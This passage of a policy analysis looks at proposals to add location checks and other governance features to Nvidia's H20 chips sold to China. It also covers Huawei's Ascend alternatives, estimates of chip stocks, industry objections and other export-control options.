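Nvidia could probably add location checks to the H20 with new software, but the regulator seems to have mistaken that possibility for a hidden tracker that already worked. Fleet Intelligence, which came later, is not hidden, since the owner of the chips has to install it.

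A legal requirement would make it harder for Nvidia to maintain its denial, at least about tracking. Chinese experts quoted in CTILS's *Experts* (2025) predicted that proof of backdoors would badly damage the company's business worldwide.

#### Why China stopped buying H20s

By December 2025 Chinese regulators had banned imports of the H20. Nobody can say exactly how much the tracking proposals contributed. US rules had blocked sales from April to July, and the summons came almost as soon as sales could resume, so Chinese companies had hardly any time to buy the chip without pressure from one government or the other.

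China's treatment of the H200 suggests that fear of tracking was a minor reason for its resistance to the H20. The H200 is also a Hopper chip, and US rules require an American laboratory to test samples from each shipment, which should worry anyone who fears tampering. Yet Chinese officials reportedly told companies in July 2026 that they could buy limited numbers for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, and should prefer Chinese chips for inference. In November, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. A government that mainly feared backdoors would have little reason to accept American chips for training its best models. Industrial policy is a more likely explanation, with China allowing imports where its own chips are weakest. Such a policy puts the H20 at a disadvantage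 because its strength is inference, where officials prefer Chinese chips.

*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire 2025), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that China almost certainly refused the H20 as a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. The United States approved the better H200 in December 2025, but China then restricted that chip too, which is hard to explain if it had only been holding out for something better. China may have wanted the still more powerful Blackwell chips, but a preference for domestic suppliers is the simpler explanation.

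Chinese companies are still eager to buy Nvidia's chips. According to AsiaOne, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, three times the price a year earlier. A company willing to pay that through unofficial channels would probably accept a location check if its government allowed it. Buyers would find workload reports or a remote off switch harder to accept, because these would give an American company or agency information about their business or power over it.

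Buyers elsewhere have more freedom to choose, and there is less evidence about how they would react. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that compulsory tracking would lead other countries to question the reliability of American AI technology. Nvidia is about to test this claim, since it plans to require overseas cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. If they comply without much protest, it will be hard to argue that a similar legal requirement would drive them away.

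### What Huawei could supply instead

Huawei has two new chips that could replace the H20, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT. They have the same processor but different memory. Epoch AI (2026) explains that the 950PR is for prefill and uses slower memory that Chinese factories can make in large quantities, while the 950DT gets Huawei's scarce high-bandwidth memory.

| | H20 | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
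|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 96 GB | 128 GB | 144 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Speed at 8 bits | 296 teraflops | about 1,000 teraflops | about 1,000 teraflops |
| Ridge point at 8 bits | 74 | about 625 | about 250 |
| Maximum tokens per second, 70-billion-parameter model, one stream | 57 | 23 | 57 |
| Estimated yearly output | about 1 million (2024) | 750,000 (2026) | 320,000 (2026) |

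The 950PR is a poor substitute for the H20 in decode because it has only 40% of the H20's memory bandwidth. The version on sale may be slower still. TrendForce, a market research firm, lists a card built on the 950PR with 112 GB of memory and 1.4 TB per second of bandwidth. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that the 950PR has 2.8 times the H20's performance, but notes that this cannot be verified because Hopper chips such as the H20 do not support the 4-bit format used in the comparison. An advantage of that size could be realistic for prefill, which benefits from the 950PR's greater computing speed.

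On paper, the 950DT has the same memory bandwidth as the H20, more memory and more than three times the computing speed. But few customers have it yet. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that the first cluster of 950DTs started operating in November, for foreign customers. CFi.CN's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026) cites analysts who expect large-scale supply only at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Epoch AI's estimate of 320,000 for this year may therefore be too high.

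#### Can Huawei make enough?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, including about 430,000 of the older Ascend 910C. It expects all 1.5 million together to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's output. A year earlier, McGuire calculated that even if Huawei increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would have less than half of Nvidia's total.

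Those comparisons are with everything Nvidia makes for the whole world. To replace the H20, Huawei needs to match only a small part of that, and mainly in memory bandwidth. The 910C has twice the bandwidth of the 950PR, or 3.2 TB per second, so Epoch AI's figures for the three chips give

$$\frac{750{,}000 \times 1.6 + 320{,}000 \times 4.0 + 430{,}000 \times 3.2}{4.0} \approx 960{,}000 \text{ H20s}.$$

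The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because most of the 950DTs in the estimate are a version with only 96 GB of memory, which may also be slower. Even so, Huawei's output this year has nearly as much memory bandwidth as all the H20s Nvidia sold in 2024.

But Huawei has few chips to spare for customers who turn away from Nvidia. Analysts cited by CFi.CN say that the 950DT is limited by production capacity, not demand. ByteDance and Alibaba were already planning orders for the 950PR in March, partly because it had become more compatible with Nvidia's software, according to RTHK (2026). If a governance feature led Chinese customers to buy 100,000 fewer Nvidia chips next year, Nvidia would lose the revenue, but Huawei could not quickly make 100,000 more chips to replace them. Chinese companies would mostly end up with less computing power, which many supporters of the requirement would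 count as a benefit.

Price also limits the switch to Huawei. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000, against roughly $12,000 for an H20, so the Huawei chip provides 40% less memory bandwidth per dollar. TrendForce reports that Chinese chipmakers pay several times the normal price for high-bandwidth memory on the grey market, and that this is raising the price of their chips.

The risk of losing customers to Huawei is small now but likely to grow towards the end of the decade. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will use up its stockpile of foreign memory this year. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its computing output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. But Epoch AI also expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and only 11 times as much in 2028.

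### Chips already delivered

Most of the H20s Nvidia will ever sell to China are probably already there. IFP estimated in April 2025 that China had roughly a million, with more than 1.3 million on order. That is consistent with a Bloomberg article reproduced by IEEE ComSoc, which cites an estimate that Nvidia sold a million H20s in 2024.

Much of the order for 1.3 million H20s probably never arrived, because the US licence requirement interrupted it and left Nvidia with unsold stock. Nvidia still sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter to April 2025, or about 380,000 at $12,000 each. IFP may have already counted some of these. China's stock is therefore likely to be between 1 million and 1.4 million, plus any H20s that Nvidia sold later under licence. If the whole order had arrived, China would have about 2.3 million.

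Nvidia no longer sells the H20 to China. On 17 November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products there, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Those products include the H20 and the H200. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them to China in the previous quarter. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Dealers may still be reselling older H20s.

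A requirement that applies at export would not cover most of this stock. Even if Congress passes the Chip Security Act this December, the first chips with a required mechanism might not ship until late 2027, given the year allowed for writing the rules.

The requirement would apply to successors to the H20, but Nvidia now has little reason to design one for China. A chip with that much memory bandwidth needs a licence anyway, and the United States has been willing to license the far more powerful H200.

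Chinese companies have turned to a different type of chip, Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics card. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of them, worth over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. AsiaOne calls the card export-compliant, which suggests that its memory bandwidth is below the reported cutoff of 1,400 GB per second in the April 2025 letter. If each card were just under that cutoff, 3 million would have about as much total memory bandwidth as a million H20s. A requirement for governance features with the same cutoff would not cover the cards unless they exceeded one of the other limits.

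A new chip like the H20 would be a bigger problem in a country such as Malaysia, where Nvidia could sell it without a licence to export to China. A location requirement could help reveal whether someone had moved the chip.

### The industry's objections

The SIA (2026), the trade association of American chipmakers, opposed the Chip Security Act in a statement on 3 March. Its president, John Neuffer, said the association was committed to preventing illegal diversion but could not support a blanket mandate for "complex, costly, and unproven" features, which might undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, CCIA and other technology associations, including the SIA, asked Congress to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) evaluate the proposals with industry experts before requiring anything.

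Asking for testing first is reasonable for workload counters and networking limits, which are far from ready. It is less persuasive for location verification, because Nvidia already offers software that estimates where its chips are, and the Chip Security Act would allow audits instead.

Other companies support the bill, including GeoComply, which signed a letter in favour of it, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. GeoComply's business is checking locations, so it could profit from a requirement, while chipmakers could lose from one.

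No estimate of the cost per chip seems to have been published, though the industry complains that governance features are costly. A software location check would add little to the cost of making a chip, but someone would have to run the landmark servers and investigate suspicious results. Each $100 of extra cost would add less than 1% to the price of an H20, and would total $100 million a year if Nvidia sold a million of them annually. New security circuits could cost more, mainly because they need years of design and testing.

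#### Security and privacy

Reber objects that attackers could exploit a built-in control. If a manufacturer can disable every chip remotely, so can anyone who steals its keys, and Nvidia's chips run in hospitals and air-traffic systems as well as AI data centres. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that Reber compared such controls to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US government encryption design that would have let officials decrypt private communications.

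This is a serious argument against renewable licences, which have to be able to stop a chip, but a much weaker one against a location check. An attacker who stole the keys for a location check could make a chip appear to be in the wrong place, but could not shut down a hospital.

How much privacy is lost also depends on the feature. IFP calls location verification based on signal delays privacy-preserving, which is fair if it reveals only the country a chip is in. Workload reports would be more intrusive on an inference chip than on a training chip, because inference handles customers' questions. Even totals of tokens or memory traffic could show a competitor how busy a service is. Countries with strict data laws might object to sending such reports to an American company.

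Opponents of the bill have also proposed better enforcement as an alternative to tracking. The DQIndia article recommends more money and staff for BIS. But location checks could help inspectors decide where to look. After prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Super Micro Computer in March, the bill's main sponsors, Senator Cotton and Representative Huizenga, wrote to the Commerce Department asking it to start using some of the bill's anti-diversion measures without waiting for Congress (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, *Cotton, Huizenga to Lutnick*, 2026).

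### Other ways to control the chips

Governance features compete for political support with simpler policies. None of these options would do much about H20s already in China, but they differ in how they would affect new chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Policy | Supporters | New inference chips for China | Chinese companies renting chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require governance features | Cotton, Huizenga, Foster, Warren | sales possible, with checks | a location check would find nothing wrong |
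| Refuse exports | IFP, McGuire | no lawful sales, but smuggling possible | no direct effect |
| Sell without features | Jensen Huang | sales possible, without checks | no direct effect |
| License remote access | BIS | no direct effect | licence needed, though probably not for H20s |

#### Refusing exports

The case for refusing exports is that no governance feature can undo the advantage a buyer gets from using the chip lawfully. McGuire calculates that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. This argument is weaker for the H20, because it would take about 20 million H20s to match the total processing performance of those H200s. IFP adds that factories could use the capacity spent on exported chips to make better ones for American and allied customers. This was a real drawback of selling the H20 in 2025,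 because it comes from the same silicon as the H100.

Refusing to allow H20 exports to China would make location checks more useful, because an H20 found there would probably be there illegally. IFP therefore supports both policies. It proposes stricter rules for exporting chips without location checks to countries where smuggling is common, which would give manufacturers a reason to add the checks. Buyers who strongly objected to the checks could still apply for chips without them, under tighter conditions. This would be less disruptive than a universal mandate, and BIS has already made location verification a condition of one of its export authorisations.

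#### Selling without features

Huang has been the best-known advocate of selling to China. In April 2026 he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Sales bring Nvidia revenue and keep Chinese developers using its software. But China's import restrictions have kept sales low even without a governance requirement, so dropping the proposal would not by itself reopen the market.

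#### Licensing remote access

The BIS rule of November 2026 deals with remote rental, which location checks cannot detect. The data centre's operator must get a licence and therefore know its customers, but the chip needs no change. The rule also applies to covered chips already in use, so it can take effect much faster than a requirement for new hardware.

BIS still has to find out when an operator breaks the rule. Billing records can help, but a customer can conceal its identity by using a subsidiary, and an operator that wants the business may not check closely. Reliable workload reports could show that a cluster was doing far more work than its declared customers would need. But BIS would probably have to extend the rule to H20s first.
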